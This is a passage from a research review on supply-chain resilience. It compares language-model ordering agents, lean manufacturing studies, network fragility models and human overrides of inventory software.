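| Qwen-3 4B after training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The limit steadied Qwen about as well as training did, but training cut its average cost much further. The limit's saving is uncertain, since Long and colleagues report 22 percent in the comparison used here but only 3 percent in another. The limit's big advantage is that a company can apply it to a model it cannot retrain.

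Setting the limit is difficult. Long and colleagues allowed each firm to spend up to twice total customer demand, which they knew in advance. A real company doesn't know future demand, and a limit based on normal demand would block orders it needed in a crisis, such as hospitals' orders for masks in March 2020. But a loose limit does little. Amar's game blocked any order above 60 units, five times average demand, and the agents still produced large swings without reaching it.

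The training games used random demand but no failed deliveries or closed factories, and the test was the standard beer game. The results show that training can make a model steady in conditions close to those it practised, but not whether it would stay steady during such disruptions. Amazon's simulations showed much the same for its learned policies.

Long and colleagues also trained a separate model for each firm, using only that firm's costs. These models did worse than Qwen without any training. The narrow objective may not explain this, because the successful version also worked best when it scored each decision on the firm's own later costs. The main remaining difference is that the successful version trained one model on the experience of all four firms, so sharing that experience may have mattered more than widening the objective.

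### When a warning makes things worse

In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) tested whether warnings help language models prepare for disruptions in a simulated supply chain. The chain had a retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and an overseas factory, with a port between the factory and the importer. Customer demand averaged four units a day.

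On day 11 all four firms received a warning that a typhoon had a 50 percent chance of closing the port. On day 15 an update raised this to 70 percent or lowered it to 30 percent. If the port closed, it stayed closed from day 17 to day 19, and the backlog lasted until about day 31. Orders took four days to arrive, so the importer could prepare only by ordering on day 11 or 12.

The researchers compared the agents with an order-up-to rule that adds a buffer to the importer's target while a warning is in force:

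buffer = k × p × D × μ.

Here p is the chance of closure, D is its length in days, μ is average daily demand, and k sets the strength of the reaction. With a 50 percent warning and k at 1, the buffer is 0.5 × 3 × 4, or six units, which equals the expected loss of supply. The best buffer was half that size. When an update pointed towards the port closing and it did close, the full buffer cut late-order costs by 41.9 but raised storage costs by 16.0 and factory costs by 13.4. When the port stayed open after the same update, the full buffer raised costs by 18.0.

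The agents were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In each game, a single model ran all four firms, and the researchers used ten sequences of customer demand.

| Who placed the orders | Cost in normal weather | Extra units ordered, days 11 to 15, if the update raised the risk | Average effect of the warning on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to rule, half buffer | 593 | 7.0 | −7.8 |
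| Order-up-to rule, full buffer | 593 | 14.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 12.5 | +17.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 25.7 | +26.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 46.8 | +61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 33.1 | +169.4 |

The warning raised average costs in all four models' chains. The increase was statistically significant for Opus and Sonnet, whose costs rose on all ten demand sequences, but not for Terra or Sol. The warning lowered the cost of the rule with the half buffer, but the saving was so small that it took 1,000 simulated demand sequences to establish.

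All the models except Terra ordered far more than the full buffer. Their retailers and wholesalers stocked up too, although the prompt showed that the port supplied only the importer. This can do harm, because goods that move to the retailer before the closure are no longer available to the importer. When Joo and colleagues made every firm in the order-up-to chain add the full buffer, the warning raised the chain's average cost by 62.8 instead of leaving it almost unchanged.

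Sonnet did much worse than Opus even though Opus ordered more, so the amount ordered doesn't explain the difference. Sonnet placed only 27 percent of its extra orders on the two days when they could still arrive in time, and it kept ordering extra while the port was shut. It also gave little weight to goods already on order, counting at most 27 percent of them, compared with 34 percent for Sterman's human players. At the retailer and factory, it tended to order more when more was already on the way. According to Joo and colleagues, *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that other language-model agents similarly neglected goods on order.

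Official alerts can also lead drug buyers to stockpile. *ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to play drug makers, a group of healthcare buyers and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). When the FDA warned of possible shortages before confirming them, the buyers' stockpiling rose from 7.7 to 16.9 percent, while total supply hardly changed. The drug makers were too unsure of future demand to add capacity, so the warnings mainly led to more orders for the same drugs.

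Regulators still have reason to make announcements. In a separate test with GPT-4o, simulated shortages lasted longer when the FDA made none. The result on early alerts is also less certain than the simulation's headline accuracy suggests. When a manufacturer had stopped production, GPT-4o's simulated shortages lasted on average only 4.5 percent longer than the real ones. But Cui and colleagues tested early alerts on shortages with no recorded cause, and GPT-4o's versions of those were about 35 percent shorter than the real ones.

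### Optimizing too hard or ordering badly

Most of these failures look like bad ordering. Joo and colleagues told every agent to minimize the cost of the whole chain, not just its own. A free warning should never make a good optimizer do worse on average, because the optimizer can ignore a warning that doesn't help. The four models lost money when they received warnings, so they were failing at the objective they had been given.

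Opus and Sonnet also kept more spare stock than the order-up-to rule, the opposite of what over-optimizing agents would do. Closing the port without warning added only 15 to Opus's costs and 14 to Sonnet's, compared with 55 for the rule. But in normal weather, Opus's extra stock made its costs 259 higher than the rule's, so the stock would have cost more than it saved even if a typhoon had closed the port in every game.

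Amar's agents made a different mistake by batching their orders. DeepSeek and GPT-6 Luna ordered nothing in 39 to 60 percent of their decisions and then bought in large lots, even though the game had no fixed cost per order to justify doing so.

Older models also made errors in the newsvendor problem, where no other firm can confuse matters. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen-2.5-72B. They measured how far each model's order stuck to average demand, using

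order = μ + (1 − α)(best order − μ),

where μ is average demand. An α of 0 gives the best order, and an α of 1 gives the average. GPT-4.1 scored 0.405, GPT-4o up to 1, and DeepSeek-V3 1.375. In the first section's example, where average demand is 100 and the best stock is 117, those scores would give stocks of about 110, 100 and 94. The seller would run short in 31, 50 and 62 percent of periods instead of 20 percent. From outside, a shop with so little stock might seem to have cut its safety stock to save money, when in fact the model had simply got the calculation wrong.

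Only Gemini avoided this error, but it produced the largest swings of the five models in the beer game. Prompts that encouraged the models to reflect reduced the error in the newsvendor problem, and sharing information reduced the swings. With shared information, GPT-4o started copying its partners' orders. This almost eliminated its swings, but firms in a supply chain that copy one another could all make the same mistake.

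The drug simulation is the best example of an objective causing the harm. Cui and colleagues penalized the buyers more for running out than for holding stock, and told them to put patient safety first. Stockpiling after an alert makes sense for a buyer with those instructions and penalties, even though it leaves less for everyone else. A more capable model might stockpile more effectively.

Most of the models in these studies are well behind those available in December 2026. All five of Zhao and colleagues' models, nearly all of Long and colleagues', and the four that Cui and colleagues used (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2) date from 2025 or earlier. Joo and colleagues tested much more recent models, and in normal weather their orders varied less than customer demand at every firm. This is real progress over Zhao and colleagues' models, which all amplified swings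 in demand, although the two studies used different games. Amar's small models are also recent but still amplified swings. Both of the newest studies set the models to use little reasoning, and neither tested the strongest models available, which might do better.

Joo and colleagues' test also gave language models little chance to use their main advantage, interpreting text, because the warning stated the probability as a number that the formula could use just as easily. A company could combine the two by having a language model estimate the risk from forecasts and news, then using a formula to set the order.

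### What companies let these agents do

There is little public evidence that large companies let language models decide purchase quantities without supervision. "AI in the supply chain" can mean chatbots, predictive models or agents. Gross (2026) reported in *Retailers bet on AI for supply chain, 'smart' shopping* that executives at Gap, Dollar General, Ulta Beauty and Kohl's described tools across this range in 2026 earnings calls.

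Walmart says its AI agents help anticipate demand, decide where to keep inventory and coordinate deliveries. In Mexico City, its "Self-Healing Inventory" system automatically reroutes surplus goods, and the company credits it with saving more than $55 million, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Extends US Supply Chain Changes to Global Operations*. Moving goods that Walmart already owns is less risky than buying more, because a mistake doesn't add to total stock or send a false signal to suppliers.

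Gieger and Metzger (2026) describe limited autonomy in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, although Metzger heads industry AI at SAP, which sells business software. They write that people still have to interpret predictions and act on them across disconnected systems, and they advise companies to decide in advance which actions need human approval. They also warn that companies using similar data and logic could all turn to the same suppliers at once. None of the experiments above tested that risk, because each supply chain had only one buyer at each stage or treated all the buyers as one.

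The most detailed evidence from operators comes from small shops that AI companies run as experiments. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude run a shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money at first. Employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Newer models and better tools later made the shop profitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

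Anthropic's partner, Andon Labs, later opened larger businesses. It gave an agent called Luna, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, $100,000 to open a San Francisco store and make a profit, as Ryan describes in *Will AI Store Managers Be Better Than Human Ones?* Luna chose and ordered the stock, including too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs runs its shops and cafés with no human decision-makers, using a lead agent and others for purchasing and logistics.

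*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account of Mona, an AI agent that ordered supplies for a Stockholm café. Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. After fresh tomatoes spoiled, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. Canned tomatoes solve the spoilage problem but don't make good sandwiches. The baristas noticed both mistakes because they had to use the ingredients. These are single anecdotes, so they can't show how often the agents order badly.

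The limits on these agents are often simple. According to Willison, in *Project Vend*, the prompt for Anthropic's first shop listed the inventory's capacity as about 30 of each product and included an instruction not to place orders "excessively larger than this". A model can misread or ignore such an instruction, but Long and colleagues' spending limit blocks the order regardless of the model's output.

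## Whether lean firms were hit harder

Studies of many firms suggest that lean manufacturers lose more sales than others when supplies run short. Estimates of how much of those losses leanness explains range from an eighth to three-quarters, depending on the method. Toyota's chip reserve suggested that holding stock helps, but Toyota had other advantages, and one company's experience can't show how lean firms fare in general.

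### How Ortiz compares firms

*Spread Too Thin* (Ortiz, 2023), by an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, provides the most direct test. Company accounts don't record whether a firm uses just-in-time production, so Ortiz searched filings and news reports for terms such as "pull system" and "zero inventory". He then read each document to confirm the year of adoption and check that it described the company itself and not a supplier. Combined with lists from earlier researchers, this gave about 185 adopters, including Ford, Dell and Boeing, among roughly 2,500 listed US manufacturers between 1971 and 2019.

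Ortiz's search misses many lean firms. In surveys from 2007 and 2015, about 70 percent of manufacturers used lean methods, but the search identified only 7 percent of his sample as lean. Many firms in his comparison group are therefore probably lean too, which would make the measured differences too small.

Ortiz compares each firm that adopted just-in-time with itself before the change and with other firms in the same sector and year. After adoption, inventory fell by about 13 percent relative to sales, while sales rose 9 percent and sales per worker rose 7.5 percent. Adopters' sales growth was also 17 percent less volatile than other firms', and their employment growth was 23 percent less volatile. Ortiz says these results are not causal. Well-run firms may be more likely both to adopt just-in-time and to grow steadily.

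To measure how adopters cope with shortages, he uses national figures on unfilled orders, which are goods customers have ordered but manufacturers haven't shipped. When unfilled orders rose 1 percent relative to new orders, sales fell 0.21 to 0.24 percent at adopters and 0.16 percent at other firms, so adopters were about 30 to 50 percent more sensitive to shortages.

Ortiz also looks at years in which bad weather struck near a supplier's headquarters. He compares customers of the same supplier in the same year, so differences between suppliers can't explain the result. Lean customers' sales fell 8.6 percent more than other customers', and their employment fell 6.6 percent more. But this test covers only 172 firms, and a looser comparison gives gaps of 2.5 and 1.4 percent, which could easily be due to chance. Bad weather at a headquarters may also miss the factory, though that would tend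 to hide an effect rather than create one.

### A model economy with fewer lean firms

These comparisons show which firms lost more, but not how much the whole economy lost. To estimate that, Ortiz built a model in which manufacturers keep a stock of materials and pay a fixed cost each time they order more. This cost varies randomly from period to period. Firms can pay to adopt just-in-time, which makes ordering cheaper on average, so those that adopt it order more often and hold less stock.

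Ortiz chose the model's costs so that simulated firms matched real ones from 1990 to 2019 on ten statistics, such as average inventory relative to sales. In the best fit, an order costs a lean firm 0.06 to 0.30 units of labour and any other firm 0.23 to 1.25.

He then re-estimated the costs of ordering and of adopting just-in-time from data for 1971 to 1989, when fewer firms had adopted it, and left the model's other costs and technology unchanged. This gives a counterfactual economy with less just-in-time. Firms in the modern economy order 38 percent more often than firms in the counterfactual one, in quantities 21 percent smaller, and earn 8.8 percent more profit. Output in the modern economy is about 8 percent higher. The gain to households is much smaller, equivalent to 0.38 percent more consumption every year.

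Finally, Ortiz subjects both economies to the same sudden rise in order costs, large enough to cut the modern economy's output by 2.2 percent, as in the United States in 2020. The counterfactual economy's output initially falls by only about 0.5 percent, a difference of about 1.7 percentage points. Over the whole recovery, the modern economy loses more than twice as much output as the counterfactual one. When he also makes materials harder to produce, the initial gap narrows to about one point.

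This gap is large partly because of how Ortiz models the shock. Ortiz adds the same amount to each kind of firm's maximum order cost, which is a much larger proportional increase for lean firms. Adding 0.3, for example, would raise the average order cost by 82 percent for lean firms and 20 percent for the rest. Firms that order often should suffer more when ordering becomes difficult, but how much more depends on this assumption.

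Ortiz also leaves out the pandemic's effects on workers and on demand for services, as well as the government's response. The model therefore treats the entire fall in output in 2020 as a supply disruption. If ordering problems caused only half of that fall, the extra loss from leanness would also be roughly half as large.

### Why the 2022 and 2023 figures differ

Ortiz's 2022 version of *Spread Too Thin* gives much milder figures. Just-in-time raises the value of firms by 1.3 percent and makes the fall in output after an unexpected shock roughly 15 percent deeper. (The detailed results put it at 13 percent, a fall of 3.4 percent instead of 3.0.)

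The two versions model different shocks. In the 2022 version, the counterfactual economy has no just-in-time production, and the shock makes producers of materials less productive, which raises the price of materials for every manufacturer, lean or not. In the 2023 version, the shock makes placing an order more expensive, and firms with little stock are most exposed to that. The gains also differ partly because the 2023 version reports profits instead of firm value.

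The 2023 figures are the better guide to delayed and unreliable deliveries because the newer shock represents them more closely. *The aggregate effects of global and local supply chain disruptions*, by Alessandria, Khan and colleagues, supports the general direction of these figures with another model. According to Ortiz, it finds that shipping delays do more damage when inventories are low. But the harm from leanness in Ortiz's own model varies several-fold with the type of disruption, so no single figure can be reliable.

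### French importers and the shutdown in China

A study of French firms offers a cleaner test of the effect of inventory itself. In January 2020, pandemic restrictions shut down part of the Chinese economy and cut supplies to some French firms. Lafrogne-Joussier, Martin and Mejean (2022), in *Supply Shocks in Supply Chains*, compared these firms with similar ones that the shutdown did not affect directly. Between February and June, the exposed firms' domestic sales fell 5.5 percent relative to the others', and their exports fell 5 percent. Firms with relatively high inventories absorbed the shock better.

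*The effects of the shortage of Chinese inputs on French firms* (2024), a later summary by the same economists, reports that imports fell 23.1 percent at firms sourcing from China, 7.4 percentage points more than at firms with suppliers elsewhere. Firms with high inventories before the crisis avoided a drop in exports. Buying from several countries helped only when a firm could find a substitute for a standardized Chinese input.

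This study avoids two problems with Ortiz's comparison. It compares firms by how much stock they held rather than by whether they had adopted just-in-time, which also changes a firm's contracts, deliveries and factory layout. It also measures stock before the shock, so goods that firms couldn't sell during the crisis can't be mistaken for a buffer. But firms chose how much stock to hold, and those that held more may have differed in other ways.

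### Why well-stocked firms can look fragile

Firms tend to hold more stock when they expect trouble. Sanz (2024), in *Supply Network Fragility, Inventory Investment, and Corporate Liquidity*, used US customs records on more than 11,000 foreign suppliers to measure how many alternative sources existed for each manufacturer's inputs. Firms with alternatives one standard deviation scarcer held 6.6 percent more input stock relative to their assets. After floods near their suppliers, firms imported more from those suppliers and built up their stocks.

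This can make stock look useless or even harmful. Suppose one firm buys ordinary bolts, holds ten days' supply and needs 15 days to replace a supplier that fails. It loses five days of production. A second firm buys a custom part, holds 40 days' supply and needs 60 days to replace its supplier, so it loses 20 days. The second firm holds four times the stock and loses four times as many days of production, but it would have lost 50 days if it had held only ten days' supply.

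When researchers can't see how risky each firm's suppliers are, this pattern leads them to underestimate how much stock protects firms, and so how much being lean harms them. They can also overestimate that harm. If just-in-time is most common among makers of complicated products such as cars and aircraft, adopters may suffer more because they need many special parts, however much stock they hold. Ortiz's comparisons within sectors remove only some of that difference.

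Not every threat leads firms to stock up. *An Examination of the Tariff-Induced "Tug of War"* (Paraskevas, Wiedmer and Craighead, 2025) found that firms in industries exposed to the 2018 US tariffs became leaner, possibly because a tariff makes each unit in stock more expensive but doesn't stop deliveries. Firms also seem to find it hard to switch suppliers. Sanz found no significant move away from Chinese suppliers up to a year after the 2018 and 2019 tariffs, which typically added 25 percent to the cost of the affected goods.

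### How a whole network can end up near collapse

Comparisons between lean and well-stocked firms miss damage that spreads to both. If a lean supplier stops and its well-stocked customer later has to stop too, both lose sales, and the difference in their losses understates the damage caused by the supplier's leanness. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2022) explain in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* how sensible choices by each firm can leave a whole network close to collapse.

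In their model, a firm needs m special inputs and has n possible suppliers for each. Each link to a supplier works with probability x. Storms, strikes and misunderstandings can all break a link, and firms can spend money to make their links stronger. If each supplier is able to produce with probability r, then a given supplier delivers with probability xr. At least one of the n suppliers of an input delivers with probability 1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ. The firm needs all m inputs, so the chance that it can produce is

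R(r) = [1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ]ᵐ.

A firm's suppliers depend on their own suppliers in the same way, so the formula applies at each stage of the chain. In a very long chain, a firm and its suppliers are in the same position, so R(r) must equal r.

If each firm needs two inputs and has two suppliers for each, the condition becomes 1 = x × u(2 − u)², where u is xr and r is not zero. For u between 0 and 1, u(2 − u)² is at most 32/27. If x is below 27/32, or about 84 percent, no positive r satisfies the condition, and production collapses. At that threshold, about 79 percent of firms can still produce. The length of the chain also matters, as applying the formula repeatedly shows.

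| Chance that each link works | Firms able to produce after 10 stages | After 30 stages |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 97% |
| 85% | 87% | 86% |
| 83% | 78% | Less than 1% |
| 80% | 42% | Less than 1% |

With 30 stages, a fall from 85 to 83 percent stops nearly all production. With ten stages, the same fall lowers the share of firms that can produce by only nine points, though a fall to 80 percent halves that share. Toyota has traced some of its suppliers ten steps up the chain, so production in real networks may drop steeply rather than collapse all at once, as it does in the theory.

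A planner choosing the strength of every link would never leave the network near the threshold where production collapses, because a little more spending there would bring an enormous gain. An individual firm lacks this incentive because its own links are too small a part of the network to move it away from the threshold, and it doesn't count its customers' losses when it fails to deliver. In the 2020 working-paper version of the study, a firm with very reliable suppliers can also spend less on its own links because of their reliability. Networks with high productivity relative to the cost of strong links stay safely above the threshold, and those with low productivity can't sustain production at all. Between these extremes, firms' choices leave the network at the threshold across a whole range of costs, so its position there is not a coincidence.

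Such a network handles isolated failures well but not a small shock to every link at once, such as an epidemic or tighter credit. This is the resilience externality from the first section, except that the loss may also be sudden. The model relates to leanness only indirectly, since it concerns the strength of relationships and not stock levels. However, holding stock shortens the chain, because a supplier that can draw on its inventory no longer depends on the stages above it.

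Elliott and colleagues prove that this fragility can occur but don't measure how many real industries are near the point of sudden collapse. The fragility requires firms to need several specialized inputs at many stages of production. The fragility disappears if each firm relies on risky sourcing for at most one input or can buy what it needs on an open market.

### The case for just-in-time

When sales fall slightly, a manufacturer with large stocks may have to cut production much more than one with small stocks. Suppose two manufacturers each sell 100 units a day, one with a target of 60 days' stock and the other with 20. Sales drop to 90 a day, and both adjust within 30 days. To match sales over those 30 days, each must cut production from 3,000 units to 2,700. The first must also reduce its stock by 600 units, so it makes only 2,100, a fall of 30 percent. The second must reduce its stock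 by only 200, so it makes 2,500, a fall of 17 percent.

Economists disagree about how much inventory management has affected the national economy. Ortiz reports that James Stock and Mark Watson found in 2002 that better inventory management had a mostly negligible effect on volatility, while Steven Davis and James Kahn concluded in 2008 that it had made the economy less volatile. In Aubhik Khan and Julia Thomas's 2007 model, inventories neither dampen nor amplify business cycles much.

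Ortiz's model also strongly supports just-in-time. Even in the first year of its crisis, the modern economy produces about 5 percent more than the counterfactual economy does in a normal year. Households' gain of 0.38 percent is modest but recurs every year. If the extra loss in a crisis starts at 1.7 percent and halves each year, it totals about 3.4 percent of a year's output, or nine years of that gain. A disruption that severe would have to strike about once a decade to cancel out the benefit. In the 2022 version, just-in-time remained worthwhile unless the shock was about ten times as severe as the one representing the pandemic.

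These figures probably overstate the gains from just-in-time. In the model, every change that made ordering cheaper after the 1980s counts as just-in-time. Ortiz suggests that some of the savings may reflect a shift from rail to trucks, which a country could keep using even if it held more stock.

Some defenders argue that good lean practice already includes a buffer. In a paper published by the trade association ASCM (2023), Suzanne de Treville, an editor of the Journal of Operations Management, says a supply chain sometimes needs "a little bit of 'butter'" in the form of spare capacity or safety stock. That policy is sensible, but if every failure counts as bad lean practice, the claim that lean works is hard to test.

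The best defense of lean practices in 2021 is that demand for goods had surged. Extra demand accounted for about three-quarters of the shortage of surgical masks in 2020 and most of the shortage of the scarcest chips in 2021. These shares are for particular products that ran short and can't be combined into a figure for the whole economy.

Ortiz's data allow a rough estimate of how long extra stock would have delayed a shortage. From 1990 to 2019, materials and unfinished goods averaged 9.2 percent of annual sales at adopters and 14.1 percent at other manufacturers. The difference equals about 18 days of sales. Materials cost only about half the sale price of the finished goods, so the difference could cover up to 34 days' use of materials. If demand exceeded supply by 17 percent, as it may have for the scarcest chips, that extra stock would have delayed a shortage by three and a half to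 seven months, whereas the chip shortage lasted more than a year.

Lean firms would also have needed this stock before the shortage began. If they had all tried to add 34 days' worth of materials during 2021, each would have raised its orders by about 9 percent that year, making the shortage worse. *Supply Chain Disruptions and Inventory Dynamics* (Dunn and Leibovici, 2023) reports that by August 2023, when supplies had eased, US firms appeared to have moved away from just-in-time towards larger stocks of inputs.

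US inventories rose from about 2004, which is also evidence against the idea that firms kept getting leaner until the pandemic. Horwich reports that industries using more imported inputs hold more inventory, and that in Carreras Valle's model, the growth of Chinese imports and improvements in technology together account for 34 percent of the rise.

### How much of the damage leanness explains

In Ortiz's comparison of firms, a lean manufacturer loses $130 to $150 of sales in a supply disruption for every $100 that an ordinary one loses. If 70 percent of manufacturers are lean, as the surveys suggest, the average loss is $121 to $135. Leanness then accounts for $21 to $35 of that loss, or roughly 17 to 26 percent.

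| Evidence | Share of the loss that leanness explains |
|---|---|
| Ortiz's comparison of firms, if 70% are lean | 17–26% |
| Ortiz's 2022 model | 12% |
| Ortiz's 2023 model, if orders become costlier to place | 77% |
| Ortiz's 2023 model, if materials also become harder to produce | About 45% |

The comparison of firms deserves the most weight because it is based on what happened to real companies, although its estimate assumes that a correlation is causal. That estimate may well be too low, since it leaves out losses that spread from one firm to another and counts many lean firms as ordinary ones. The 77 percent figure is probably too high, because it depends on a shock that falls mainly on firms that order often.

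Leanness plausibly explains between a fifth and a half of the output that manufacturers lose when supplies fail, with the lower half of that range more likely. It probably explains less of the 2021 shortages, because a few weeks of extra stock can't meet a year of higher demand. The same stock helps much more in a stoppage that lasts weeks, like the one French importers faced in early 2020.

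## How operators detected fragility and which corrections lasted

If leanness explains at least a fifth of manufacturers' losses when supplies fail, some of those losses were avoidable. In most of the cases here, someone had a warning well before the failure, often years before, but operators mostly acted afterwards.

| Case | First warning | Who saw it | Delay before action | Correction | Did it last? |
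|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota, 2011 | Fire at a brake-parts supplier in 1997 | Toyota's managers | 14 years | Supplier database, months of chips | Yes, still in use in 2021 |
| Other carmakers, 2021 | Earthquake in 2011 | The Japanese car industry | 10 years | Deals with chipmakers, shared supplier data | Suppliers saw little restocking by July 2026 |
| US mask stockpile, 2020 | Flu pandemic used up most N95s in 2009 | Federal officials | 11 years | Restocking with relief money | Unclear after 2020 |
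| Amazon, 2020 | Surge in COVID-19 searches in February 2020 | Outside analysts, among others | Over a year to get enough space | Essential goods first, far more warehouses | Partly; it gave up some space from 2022 |
| Target, 2022 | Inventory up 43 percent in April 2022 | Anyone reading its accounts | Under two months | Markdowns and cancelled orders | A one-off |
| Southwest, 2022 | Complaints about crew software from 2014 | The pilots' union | 8 years | Patched software, better control centre | In place in 2025, but no similar storm has tested it |
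| IndiGo, 2025 | Notice of new rest rules, at least 10 months ahead | The airline and its regulator | Until the collapse | Smaller schedule, reports on standby crews | Partly; the regulator extended some relief to March 2027 |

Target acted quickly because its problem was a surplus, which sat in its warehouses and appeared in its quarterly accounts. Most of the other operators took years to deal with their thin buffers, which saved money until they ran out. The table is biased because it includes only operators that got into trouble. Nobody has counted the similar warnings that unions and planners may have given, perhaps often, at companies where nothing went wrong.

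### Why routine figures looked healthy

Southwest completed 99.1 percent of its flights in the autumn before its collapse. A completion rate falls only after the airline has run out of ways to replace missing crews, so the rate can stay high while the reserve shrinks. Other figures, such as IndiGo's crew utilization and Cisco's order book, improved as the danger grew.

After recovering quickly from the 1997 fire, Toyota wrongly concluded that its system worked. The fire had disrupted the supply of a brake part, which other suppliers could replace much more easily than a microcontroller.

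The people who dealt with exceptions often knew more than the figures showed. Southwest's pilots had complained about its crew software for years, and officials who rehearsed a flu pandemic in 2019 expected shortages of protective equipment. Managers can learn some of what these people know by measuring the buffer itself. Useful measures include the share of standby crews in use, the number of crew changes waiting for a scheduler, and the days of stock left for a part with only one source. IndiGo now has to report the share of its standby crews in use to its regulator.

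### When human overrides help

The quickest correction is to let staff overrule the software when they have information it lacks. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested this at a US car parts retailer. The retailer's software flagged underperforming products for removal, and the buyers rejected more than half of its recommendations. In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, some stores followed the buyers' overrides, while other, randomly selected stores followed the software.

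The overrides reduced profit by 5.77 percent overall but raised it by more than 23 percent for products new to the market, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). A new part has no sales history for a forecast to use, but the retailer's buyers could ask contacts at the original manufacturers what was selling, because car dealers handle repairs during the warranty period and buy their parts from those manufacturers.

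These overrides preserved slack by keeping parts on the shelf that the software would have removed. The 5.77 percent is roughly what that slack cost over one year. The trial could have measured the slack's value in a supply crisis only if one had happened during those 12 months.

In a second experiment at a spare-parts chain, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Dayton Steele let merchants change the forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, but the algorithm still set the stock. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that this raised profit by 4.92 percent compared with full automation. The first experiment was about dropping products and the second about forecasting demand, so the type of decision may explain the different results, and the two experiments don't establish that people should adjust inputs and leave outputs alone.

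A merchant can know something useful and still make the forecast worse. If e is the software's error and a is the merchant's adjustment, the variance of the new error is

Var(e + a) = Var(e) + Var(a) + 2Cov(e, a).

Every adjustment adds noise, Var(a). The adjustments make the forecast less noisy only if they offset the software's errors enough that Cov(e, a) is below −Var(a)/2. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's *Web Appendix* to the study puts the added noise at 2,361 and the covariance at −2,065, so the adjustments cut the variance by 2 × 2,065 − 2,361, or about 1,770.

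Most of this effort achieved little. Merchants changed the forecasts for about 80 percent of established products, whether or not those products earned much. The 10 percent of products with the highest total margins produced 66 percent of the net gain, and the top 20 percent produced 97 percent. The adjustments reduced profit on some low-margin products.

Staff overrides can also reduce buffer stock. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examined orders for perishable goods at an upmarket European chain. Staff ordered less than the system proposed 15 percent of the time when a product had been in stock all week, and 21 percent of the time when it had recently run out. A plausible reason is that managers judge demand by past sales, which are lower when a product runs out. If a shop sells all 30 of its punnets of strawberries by mid-afternoon, real demand might have been 45. A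 good system estimates the missing sales and proposes about 45, but a manager who remembers selling 30 thinks this is too high and cuts the order, and the shop runs out again. The study's simulations suggest that blocking such cuts after a stockout would prevent some repeat shortages and add little stock.

Some overrides reveal a cost that the ordering system's objective leaves out. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* found that managers at five supermarkets consistently ordered earlier than the system advised. Managers may do this when their incentives differ from the system's goal of minimizing cost. For example, a manager who lacks the staff to unpack a large delivery on a busy day has good reason to spread the work out. In that case, the company should add unpacking costs to the objective instead of blocking the override.

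### Overrides during a disruption

People have the most reason to distrust software in a crisis, because conditions no longer match its data. In *Algorithm aversion during disruptions*, Wang, Sanchez Rodrigues and colleagues studied managers at a European online grocer in 2020. The company's system used an order-up-to rule, but purchasing managers could easily change the safety stock, and they raised it well above the recommended level for many products.

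Wang and colleagues then simulated what would have happened if the managers had followed the rule. The 28 products would have been in stock on about 93 percent of days instead of 84 percent, a relative rise of 10.6 percent. Average stock would probably have been lower too. The managers were right that they needed more protection, but they seem to have added it to the wrong products or at the wrong times.

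The company's rule appears to have estimated uncertainty from the last 30 days of forecast errors, which is slow. A method called exponential smoothing reacts faster by updating the variance each day:

new variance = (1 − β) × old variance + β × (latest error)².

Five days after typical errors jump from 10 units to 30, the 30-day method's estimate has risen only to about 15, while the smoothed estimate, with β at 0.5, is almost 30. At a safety factor of 2, the safety stock is 59 units with smoothing and 31 with the 30-day method. In the simulation, smoothing kept products in stock on about 98 percent of days.

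These gains are probably too large. Wang and colleagues used recorded sales as demand, so on days when the grocer ran out, the simulated rule had less demand to meet than the managers did. The study covers only one distribution centre. The rule also adjusted to its own recent errors, and one with a fixed safety stock might have done worse than the managers.

Wang and colleagues suggest that people abandon algorithms in a crisis partly because they are short of time. Staff are off sick or dealing with emergencies, so users can't learn how the software handles the new conditions, and developers can't improve it or train the users. If this is right, spare staff time also helps a company keep using its optimizers properly.

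Removing people altogether has its own risks. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention automated pricing that listed thousands of products at £0.01 and cost many small sellers up to £100,000. As a compromise for restocking vending machines, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, propose limiting how many recommendations a person can override at a time. A worker who can change only three of 40 quantities has to choose the three that matter most. But a fixed limit could be a serious handicap in an emergency, when all 40 might be wrong.

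### Stress tests at Ford

Overrides depend on somebody noticing a problem. Operators can look for weak points in advance with a stress test, which involves removing each supplier in a model and calculating the damage. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* describes one that David Simchi-Levi and colleagues built with Ford over three years. Floods in Thailand had stopped a second-tier supplier in 2011 and idled one of Ford's most profitable product lines worldwide.

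The test compares time to recover with time to survive. Time to recover is how long a supplier's site needs to return to full output after a disruption. Time to survive is how long the carmaker can keep meeting demand without that site. If the time to recover is longer, the carmaker loses production.

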